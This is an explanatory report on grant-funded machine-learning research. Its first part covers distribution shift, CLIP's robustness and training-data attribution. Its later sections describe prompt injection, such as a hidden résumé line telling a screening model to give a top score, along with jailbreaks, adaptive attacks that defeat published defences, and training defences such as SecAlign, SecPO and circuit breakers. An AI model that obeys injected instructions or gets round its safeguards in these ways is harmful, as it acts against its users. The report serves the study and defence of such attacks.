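A second comparison avoids the problem. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models on the same pictures, none of which these models had helped make. The models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap would presumably be smaller on normal photographs, because the pictures are strange by design. But the fellowship staff were worried specifically about unfamiliar inputs, and on these the robust models' category boundaries still differed from people's.

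## What did the labs study besides adversarial attacks?

Much of the grantees' later research did not involve adversarial attacks. The grantees studied how well models perform on data unlike their training data (distribution shift) and why models give the answers they do. The training data often mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Although the grants were meant to reduce the risks from AI, some of this work probably also made models more capable.

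### Accuracy on new data follows a line

Ludwig Schmidt helped collect new ImageNet photographs in 2019, and the classifiers that were more accurate on the original photographs were also more accurate on the new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) examined how general this pattern is. Schmidt and Aditi Raghunathan both worked on the study, which was released in July 2021, shortly before they received their grants. It tested more than 3,000 models, each on data like its training data and on data from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

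Most of the points fell along a line, although existing theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be and would have allowed the points to scatter widely. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of the dataset, the fit had an R² of 0.997, where 1 means that every point lies exactly on the line. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Old methods such as random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or using only 1% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it.

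The line is straightest when both accuracies are converted with Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function from randomized smoothing. Miller and colleagues give a simple case that explains why. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}\right)$$

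For the new data, multiply μ by α, move it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread of the clouds by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

When the inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ, so the last term nearly vanishes. This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ that is the same for every linear classifier. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on the new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%. But an attacker who knows θ can point Δ directly against it, which makes the last term as large as possible. We can therefore infer little about a classifier's robustness to attacks from its ordinary accuracy.

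The pattern also fails under some shifts that involve no attacker. Models that were 95% accurate on breast tissue images from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44. As the simple case predicts, R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images.

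*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) later used the line to estimate accuracy on new data from how often pairs of models agree, which requires no correct labels for that data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found another exception in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. Noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on new data. Practitioners therefore can't assume the line holds for a new application without checking.

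### Why was CLIP more reliable?

Very few models in these comparisons were far above the line. The main exception was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with captions from the web, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Most ImageNet models lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on Schmidt's new photographs, but CLIP lost only 6.

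Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to find the cause. Schmidt was the senior member of this team. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model f lies above the line for ordinary ImageNet models:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\right)$$

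Here β converts a model's ImageNet accuracy into the accuracy the line predicts on new data. If the line predicts 63% and the model scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. Subtracting the prediction matters because a model can do better on new data just by being better overall.

The five candidate causes were the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used for classifying, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for placing matching pairs close together. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset moves a model along the line.

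To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images and text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Varying the classifying phrases in over a hundred ways improved robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would have. Other models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet alone showed little or no benefit.

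The remaining possible explanation was the kind of images used for training. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs without using the captions. They then taught it the ImageNet classes using the 11% of photographs whose captions contained exactly one class name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although its training had made almost no use of language.

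Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters, but they provide weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because the researchers didn't vary diversity separately from the other differences between image collections. OpenAI had also kept CLIP's training images private, so nobody outside the company could check for a simpler explanation, such as CLIP having been trained on pictures much like the test images.

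### Had CLIP seen the test images?

Wieland Brendel's group in Tübingen tested that explanation on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in a popular test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

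The group filtered the web images so that they were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch. This left out 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest labelled 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. The line predicts only about 14% for a model with its ImageNet accuracy. The group concluded that similar images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

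A year later the same group overturned its own conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reported that the supposedly corrected training set still contained more than 11 million drawings, paintings and other artistic renditions. Removing dog sketches that resemble a test sketch still leaves sketches of cats and cars, from which a model can learn how sketches represent objects.

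This time the group labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort millions more. They set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural really were. They then trained a new CLIP model on the 57 million accepted images. After removing misplaced images from the test sets too, they compared this model with others trained on equally large collections that included renditions.

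| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP's training data contained no renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images didn't fall. The relative loss was about the same for every training set from 4 million to 57 million images, so it probably wouldn't disappear with a few hundred million. Training on natural images improved accuracy on renditions somewhat, but adding a small number of renditions improved it far more.

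This result makes CLIP much less encouraging for Open Philanthropy's purposes. CLIP mostly didn't encounter the unfamiliar inputs that had worried the fellowship staff, because its training data included so much of the web that few test images were new to it. Collecting more data is a good way to prepare a model for sketches, but it requires that examples of the situation that matters already exist.

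Fang and colleagues' main claim has held up better, and Brendel's group has since extended it to language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on both general text and the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a curve of the form

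$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where each E is the lowest loss that a model trained on a given collection could reach, and K and κ describe the curve's shape. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size or the training settings had almost no effect, and neither did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different design. The main models that the group trained had only about 420 million parameters, so the evidence is weaker for models of the size that companies now sell.

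### Fine-tuning can spoil good features

Developers usually start with a model that has already been trained on a large dataset, which is called pretraining, and adapt it to their task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. Fine-tuning normally gives better accuracy, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that it often gives worse accuracy on data that differs from the fine-tuning data.

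A small example shows how this can happen. A model multiplies an input (x₁, x₂) by two feature weights, (b₁, b₂), adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a final weight v. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 2 would make every answer correct. But x₂ is zero in all the training examples for the new task.

Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 2. If fine-tuning starts with v = 0, it changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It doesn't change b₂, because x₂ is zero in training and so gives b₂ no gradient. With very small training steps, the result is v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model is now right on every training example, but for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because fine-tuning adapted the first feature to the new task but not the second.

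Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. The proof also suggests a remedy, linear probing before fine-tuning. In the example, v is then already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Other researchers had occasionally trained models in these two steps, but not to make them more robust.

| Method | Average, familiar data | Average, new data | Trained on sketches, tested on other styles | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close copy |
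|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Across ten datasets of new data, the two-step method averaged almost 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same amount of computing. Stopping fine-tuning early did not produce the same gain. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the new data itself to choose the best stopping point, which a developer could not normally do, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. They also confirmed, on one set of animal photographs, that the two-step method changed the network's features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

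Linear probing only beats fine-tuning if the pretrained features are good and the new data is quite different. With features from an older, weaker pretraining method, fine-tuning scored 71% on new animal photographs and linear probing scored 66%. Kumar and colleagues expected their results to become more important as pretraining improved. But their largest network was tiny by 2026 standards, and their proof covers only linear networks, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

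### Rare sentences

Robin Jia's grant covered unfamiliar data as well as attacks. His earlier test relied on adding misleading sentences. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) instead took existing datasets and changed which examples went into the training and test sets.

Datasets are normally divided into training and test sets at random, so many test examples resemble training examples. Godbole and Jia instead used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each sentence was, then put the most likely sentences in the training set and the least likely in the test set. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on part of each dataset and used it to score only the rest, because a model assigns unnaturally high likelihoods to sentences it has trained on.

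The new division raised error rates by 59% on turning questions into database queries, 93% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 33% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the first task, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 66.0%. Part of this drop came from sentence length, because longer sentences are less likely. When Godbole and Jia compared only sentences of similar length, accuracy was 71.3%, so more than half of the drop remained. Tests built from one model's mistakes usually put that model at a disadvantage, but this test was fair to GPT-2, which trailed a stronger model by about 9 points under either division.

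All the examples still came from the same datasets, so this is a milder challenge than a real change of setting. Jia also worked on a study of such changes, *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether language models that need fewer examples to learn a task also cope better with data from a new setting. Larger models needed fewer examples on all three tasks tested, but they became more robust on average only at judging whether reviews were positive. Even on that task, larger models trained on single sentences did better than smaller ones on single sentences but no better on whole paragraphs.

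### Tracing answers to training examples

If training data matters so much, it would be useful to know which examples led a model to a particular answer. Aleksander Mądry's group developed a method for this in *Datamodels*, by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022). The direct approach is to remove some examples, train again and see what changes, but there are far too many possible combinations to try. A datamodel predicts the result without the training. For one chosen test image, it has the form

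$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta_j \, \mathbf{1}[\,j \in S'\,]$$

S′ is the set of examples used in training, and the bracket equals 1 if example j is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Each θⱼ therefore measures how much example j pushes the model towards the right answer on that image. The predicted quantity is the correct label's raw score minus the highest score of any other label, which is positive when the model is right.

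To find these weights for CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They then fitted the weights by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. Optimised code cut each training run to 17 seconds, so eight processors could train all the networks in about a week.

Adding up the effects of single training examples predicted a deep network's scores accurately, though the complexity of training gave little reason to expect this. On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual scores, averaged over repeated training runs, was above 0.99. The weights also showed that many of the model's answers depend on a small number of training images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the total, was enough to make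 the model wrong, as was mislabeling 35. Large weights also revealed test images with near-copies in the training set, the problem Brendel's group later examined for CLIP.

Nobody could train a large language model 300,000 times. *TRAK* (2023), from the same group, estimates the influence of each training example using gradients from a handful of trained models, instead of the thousands or tens of thousands that earlier methods needed to be accurate. It is about as fast as other gradient-based methods and much better at predicting the effect of changing the data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) builds on both methods and reports that training data has similar effects on small and large models. If that holds for the largest models, developers could study a small model and apply the results to one too expensive to retrain.

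### Looking inside networks

Brendel also studied feature visualization, a popular way of explaining what happens inside an image classifier. A computer optimises a picture to activate one part of the network as strongly as possible. If the picture is full of dog snouts, researchers may conclude that this part detects dogs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Brendel and his colleagues built networks whose visualizations displayed whatever pattern they chose, while the networks handled real photographs as before. They also found that ordinary networks process visualizations quite differently from photographs. The second finding is more worrying, because the first shows only that a dishonest developer could fool an inspector.

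Dimitris Tsipras studied how language models learn from examples in a prompt while their parameters stay fixed. It was unclear whether they learn a new rule from the examples or just recognise a task from their training. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) made the question precise by training transformers from scratch on numbers. For example, a prompt might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2, then end with (2, 1) for the model to answer. If the hidden rule is linear, the answer must be 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

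After training on many random rules, the transformers handled linear rules they had never seen about as well as least squares, the best standard method for the problem. They also matched or beat specialised algorithms on decision trees and small neural networks. A transformer can therefore learn to run something like a learning algorithm, though models trained on ordinary text may not do the same. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) extended the work to more complicated rules and identified some of the steps that trained transformers carry out.

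Shibani Santurkar went on to study how language models answer questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), she and her colleagues gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. A model gives each option a probability, which can be compared with the share of people in a group who chose it. One OpenAI model, tuned using human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Such a model misrepresents even a group that mostly approves of a president, because it leaves out nearly all the group's disagreement. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but the same surveys can be given to any newer model.

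### Did the work also make models more capable?

The obvious objection to funding this research is that much of it helps people build better models, not only safer ones. Schmidt's work is the clearest example. He helped create LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images intended, according to its title, for "training next generation image-text models". He also worked on DataComp, a project for designing better training sets, and on OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP's training code. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably consider this a drawback of supporting him.

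The linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data strengthens the objection. If improving one reliably improves the other, companies will improve both for commercial reasons, and a funder worried about safety can add little. Miller and colleagues anticipated and rejected this argument because some shifts in the data don't follow the line, and better pretraining data can lift models above it. Liu and colleagues' language results support them, since larger models often became more capable without becoming more robust.

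The best defence of the datasets is that researchers need access to training data to study its effects. Fang and colleagues called for more work on dataset design because changes to the training method had done little for robustness. Open data also lets outsiders check companies' claims. Brendel's group needed LAION's public images to show that CLIP's apparent grasp of sketches came from seeing sketches in training. Both of the group's CLIP studies used the OpenCLIP code, and the classifiers that sorted natural images from renditions started from a model trained on two billion LAION images.

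This defence doesn't show that the benefits outweighed the harms, but public datasets probably did little to speed up the leading companies. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million private images before LAION existed, and Google researchers were using four billion captioned images by late 2021. Public datasets mainly helped people without such collections, including university researchers, smaller companies and developers of open models. How much that matters depends on whether one worries more about how fast the leading companies advance or about how many others can follow them. The objection is much weaker against the studies of fine-tuning, rare sentences, feature visualizations and opinions, which mostly revealed faults in models or ways to repair them.

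## What did the labs do about language models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the last of the 2021 grants. Several grantees' labs then worked on chatbots, on models that read images, and on agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email or a web browser. Three of their defences did very well in early tests but failed against attacks designed for them. David Wagner's group has since built much stronger defences, partly by returning to the kind of adversarial training that Mądry and his co-authors had developed for images.

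### Keeping instructions and data apart

Wagner's group at UC Berkeley studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For instance, a job applicant could add a line in tiny print to a résumé, telling the screening model to give this application the top score.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares a weakness in language models to an old one in payphones. Language models receive the developer's instruction and the outside data as a single piece of text. Similarly, phone switches took control tones from the same line that carried the caller's voice, so people could phone for free by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies eventually gave control signals a separate channel.

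StruQ creates two channels as follows:

1. A program outside the model puts the instruction and the data into separate fields, divided by special markers. It deletes anything in the data that imitates the markers.
2. The researchers take an ordinary training set of instructions and answers, and leave half of the examples unchanged.
3. In the other half, wherever an example includes data, they add an instruction from a different example to that data. Sometimes they put a fake answer before it, as if the model had already finished its real task.
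4. They train the model to answer the real instruction every time and ignore the added one.

On a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, the best hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time before this training and 1% afterwards. Among attacks that search automatically for effective wording, one fell from 97% to 9%, and another, which uses the model's gradients, fell from 97% to 58%. The quality of the model's normal answers hardly changed.

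The group's next defence addressed a gap in this training, which rewards the right answer but never shows the model a wrong one. For an image classifier with ten labels that hardly matters, since making "dog" more likely makes the other nine less likely. But a language model can give an astronomical number of answers, so making one more likely has little effect on any particular other. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained models to prefer one answer over another, with the loss

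$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is a text with an injection, y_w is the answer to the real instruction, and y_l is the answer to the injected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is that probability before this training began, so r(y) is how many times more likely the answer y has become. β is a constant, set to 0.1, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ is applied to 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the good answer as likely as before but divides the probability of the bad one by e³⁰, σ is applied to 3 and the loss drops to 0.05. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the training set already contains the answer to each injected instruction.

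The table shows how often the most successful of three automated attacks worked on two open models. The researchers had not used any of these attacks in training.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

SecAlign damaged larger models. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and tested the model on office tasks, such as reading a landlord's notice and adjusting a rent payment. The share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data during training, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In these tasks, that was often the user's request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply.

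The new version, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also trains the model on its own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model. With these changes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attack success fell to 1.9%, from 14.7% without a defence. This model completed more tasks with the defence than without it, but on three other models the group tested, completion fell by one or two percentage points.

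### Stronger attackers

An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, using much more computation than most earlier evaluations had. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and every time against StruQ. Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped develop StruQ, ran some of these experiments.

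Nasr and colleagues saw this as a repeat of what had happened with images. Training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, had not protected them from new attacks. Searching for the worst attack on the current model at every step (the inner maximum of adversarial training) had worked, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. Wagner's group had deliberately left out this step because the best gradient attack took over 30 minutes per example. The group estimated that using it in training would take thousands of GPU hours even for a small dataset.

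### Bringing the attack into training

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, made the search affordable by using other language models instead of gradients, and by running it on many examples at once:

1. Start with a simple injected instruction, as in SecAlign.
2. Have an attacker model propose eight new versions of it.
3. Give each version to the model in training, and have a judge model score how far its answer obeys the injection.
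4. Keep the version with the highest score and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.
5. Train the model on the final version.

This approximates the inner maximum with 240 attempts per example. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The group also reused the attacks it had found to train a larger model without a new search.

SecPO changes the loss as well. SecAlign's loss discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour, in order to keep it useful. But the original model is easy to fool, so on injected texts this holds the new model close to bad behaviour. An ideal defended model would respond to an injected text exactly as the original model responds to the same text without the injection:

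$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

No such ideal model exists, but the researchers can calculate the right-hand side because they made every injected text from a clean one. SecPO uses this value in place of π_ref. Training on stronger attacks cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

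Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, a related project in the same group, also compare injected texts with clean ones, but they do it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The model in training answers an injected text. The original model, which sees only the clean text, then rates each token z_t of that answer:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{injected}}, z_{<t})$$

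where z_{<t} stands for the tokens before z_t. If the model in training gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the original model gives it 0.001, the score is −6.2, and training makes that token less likely. This helps with answers that do the user's task and then obey the injection too. Methods that give the whole answer one score can't tell the model which half was wrong.

The next table compares these defences on Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In the first test, a language model trained to break the defence gets ten tries per example. The second test uses agent tasks, and a task counts as broken if any of 800 attempts succeeds.

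| Defence | Trained attacker | Agent tasks, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 78.8% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | – |
| SecPO | 1.8% | 8.8% |

In the agent test, the SecPO model was about as secure as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is at least a hundred times larger and has additional safeguards. SecPO training also barely affected the model's usefulness, and its average score on six ordinary benchmarks was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after.

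SecOPD trained only on simple injections, so a better training signal can evidently achieve a lot without a search for strong attacks. The lesson from images may therefore be slightly too strict, although SecPO, which includes that search, did better than SecOPD on the test used for both.

These numbers probably understate the remaining risk. Both tests used automated attackers, and people can be better at finding attacks that work. In one part of the study by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The defences also depend on the surrounding software correctly marking which text the model should trust.

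### Models that read images

Matthias Hein's group protected models that read images by retraining only one part of them. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, connects a language model to the image encoder from CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. By altering the picture slightly, an attacker can change those numbers enough to make the language model describe something else. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh, Croce and Hein retrained the encoder so that an altered picture gives nearly the same numbers as the original. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) writes their method, called FARE, as

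$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i) - g_\omega(x_i + \delta_i) \right\|_2^2$$

where g_CLIP is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and g_ω is the new one. The inner maximum finds the permitted change that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original output for the unaltered picture. The outer minimum then brings the two back together. No change at all is also permitted, so the new encoder has to match the old one on ordinary pictures too. Developers can therefore put it into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

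FARE needs no labels or captions. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify labelled pictures. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that this led to overfitting.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two encoders inside LLaVA. Higher caption scores mean that the model's captions more closely resemble ones that people wrote.

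| Test | Attack limit | Ordinary CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score | No attack | 100.3 | 87.6 |
| Caption score | 4/255 | 9.6 | 55.0 |
| Caption score | 8/255 | 5.1 | 39.0 |
| Questions answered correctly | No attack | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Questions answered correctly | 4/255 | 14.0% | 30.9% |
| Questions answered correctly | 8/255 | 12.5% | 25.9% |

This encoder was trained against changes of up to 4/255, but it kept some protection at 8/255. The most effective attack in the study, at that larger size, cut its caption score to 13.0, compared with 1.1 for ordinary CLIP. The encoder loses more performance on unaltered pictures than one would like in a product.

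Two other studies from 2026 had mixed results. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* presents a newer method that beats FARE at 8/255, but by only 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* tested robust versions of CLIP on naturally difficult pictures and found that they mostly did worse than ordinary CLIP. This fits what Taori and colleagues found for ImageNet classifiers.

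### Circuit breakers

In 2023 Zico Kolter's group found that users could get safety-trained chatbots to comply with requests that the chatbots normally refuse. The following year Kolter, as an adviser to the company Gray Swan AI, co-wrote a paper proposing a defence, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024). Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse leaves its ability to produce harmful text intact, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still use that ability. They instead tried to disrupt the internal states that lead to such text, whatever prompt produced them.

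Their method uses two sets of examples. One contains harmful text, and the other contains normal conversations and refusals, which the model should keep handling as before. With r₀ for the internal state of the original model and r for that of the model in training, the loss is

$$L = c_s \max\left(0, \cos\left(r_0(x_s), r(x_s)\right)\right) + c_r \left\| r_0(x_r) - r(x_r) \right\|_2$$

where x_s is a harmful example and x_r is an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's state on harmful text away from the original until the two are unrelated, and then stops. The second term keeps the model's states on ordinary text where they were. At first all the weight is on the first term, and by the end of training the two weights are equal. When the finished model starts to write something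 harmful, it should end up in a state from which it can't continue sensibly.

Zou and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers, under nine different attacks and with no attack. Circuit breakers cut the model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed its ability on ordinary tasks. On Mistral 7B, they cut compliance from 76.7% to 9.8%, and the model's conversation score fell from 7.60 to 7.53. A version of Mistral adversarially trained against one particular attack still complied 31.7% of the time, and its conversation score was 6.00.

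Circuit breakers also worked when the attack came through an altered image. They offer a different kind of protection from Hein's. They can stop an altered image from triggering harmful text even if the image encoder is easy to fool, but they aren't designed to stop the model from calling a dog a truck.

A year later, Nasr and colleagues achieved a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on the same set of harmful requests that the developers had used. Rando and colleagues had already pointed out a precedent, in which newer attacks defeated detectors that used a network's internal states to identify adversarial images.

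### Evaluating and training for safety

*DecodingTrust* (2023), which Dawn Song co-wrote with many others, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and adversarial robustness. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safeguards, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. Prompt injection also exploits a model's ability to follow instructions. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes the study as one of the first broad evaluation protocols for companies' private models. OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

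Cihang Xie's group worked on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *STAR-1* (2025), the group tried to make these models safer with only about 1,000 training examples, far fewer than the number of images it had used for image classifiers.

### Do AI companies use these defences?

OpenAI used an idea closely related to StruQ in GPT-4o mini. Its "instruction hierarchy" gives priority to the developer's instructions, then the user's, then any in tool outputs. Chen and colleagues describe it as a generalization of StruQ that appeared several months after their first version, but they don't say that OpenAI took the idea from them.

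Meta researchers co-wrote both SecAlign papers, and the Meta-SecAlign team released its models under licences that allow commercial use. Gray Swan AI combined circuit breakers with related methods in its model, Cygnet. The largest companies keep their defences private, so it is harder to tell whether they train their main products in these ways.

Chen and colleagues compared some commercial models with Meta-SecAlign on fixed attacks. Against GPT-5, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded on agent tasks, but 52.6% succeeded on simpler text tasks, compared with 4.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. Against Gemini 3 Pro, 2.3% succeeded on agent tasks and 74.6% on text tasks. Companies may have concentrated on agents because an injection can do the most damage there.

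### What carried over from images?

In its case for the grants, Open Philanthropy assumed that methods developed using small changes to images would carry over to more powerful systems. Adversarial training did carry over. FARE uses it almost unchanged, and SecPO keeps its structure but replaces the gradient search with language models.

Adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defence, took longer to carry over to language models. Brendel, Tsipras and Mądry had recommended it in the 2019 guide they wrote with Carlini, but Nasr and colleagues found that many developers of language model defences still relied on old lists of attacks, and considered adaptive testing of these defences worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

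FARE still uses a fixed limit on the change to each pixel because its inputs are pictures, but text has no clear equivalent. Rando and colleagues note that researchers working on text almost always let the attacker write anything, and sometimes even let the attacker retrain the model. That rules out certificates like those from randomized smoothing. It also makes a failed attack less informative. Gradients work poorly on words, so the search may have missed a good attack that a person would have found.

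Scoring is harder too. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which can be wrong or fooled. Even a simple criterion can produce errors. One benchmark for prompt injection counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. When Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand, they found 67 false alarms, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is part of "indicate". They switched to nine votes from three judge models, which made no mistakes on the same answers.

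Rando and colleagues have since retitled their paper more bluntly to say that this field "is not making any progress" on language models. They consider the objection that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that researchers could also define toy problems for text, such as attacks of a fixed length, and recommend more work on narrow questions with precise answers.

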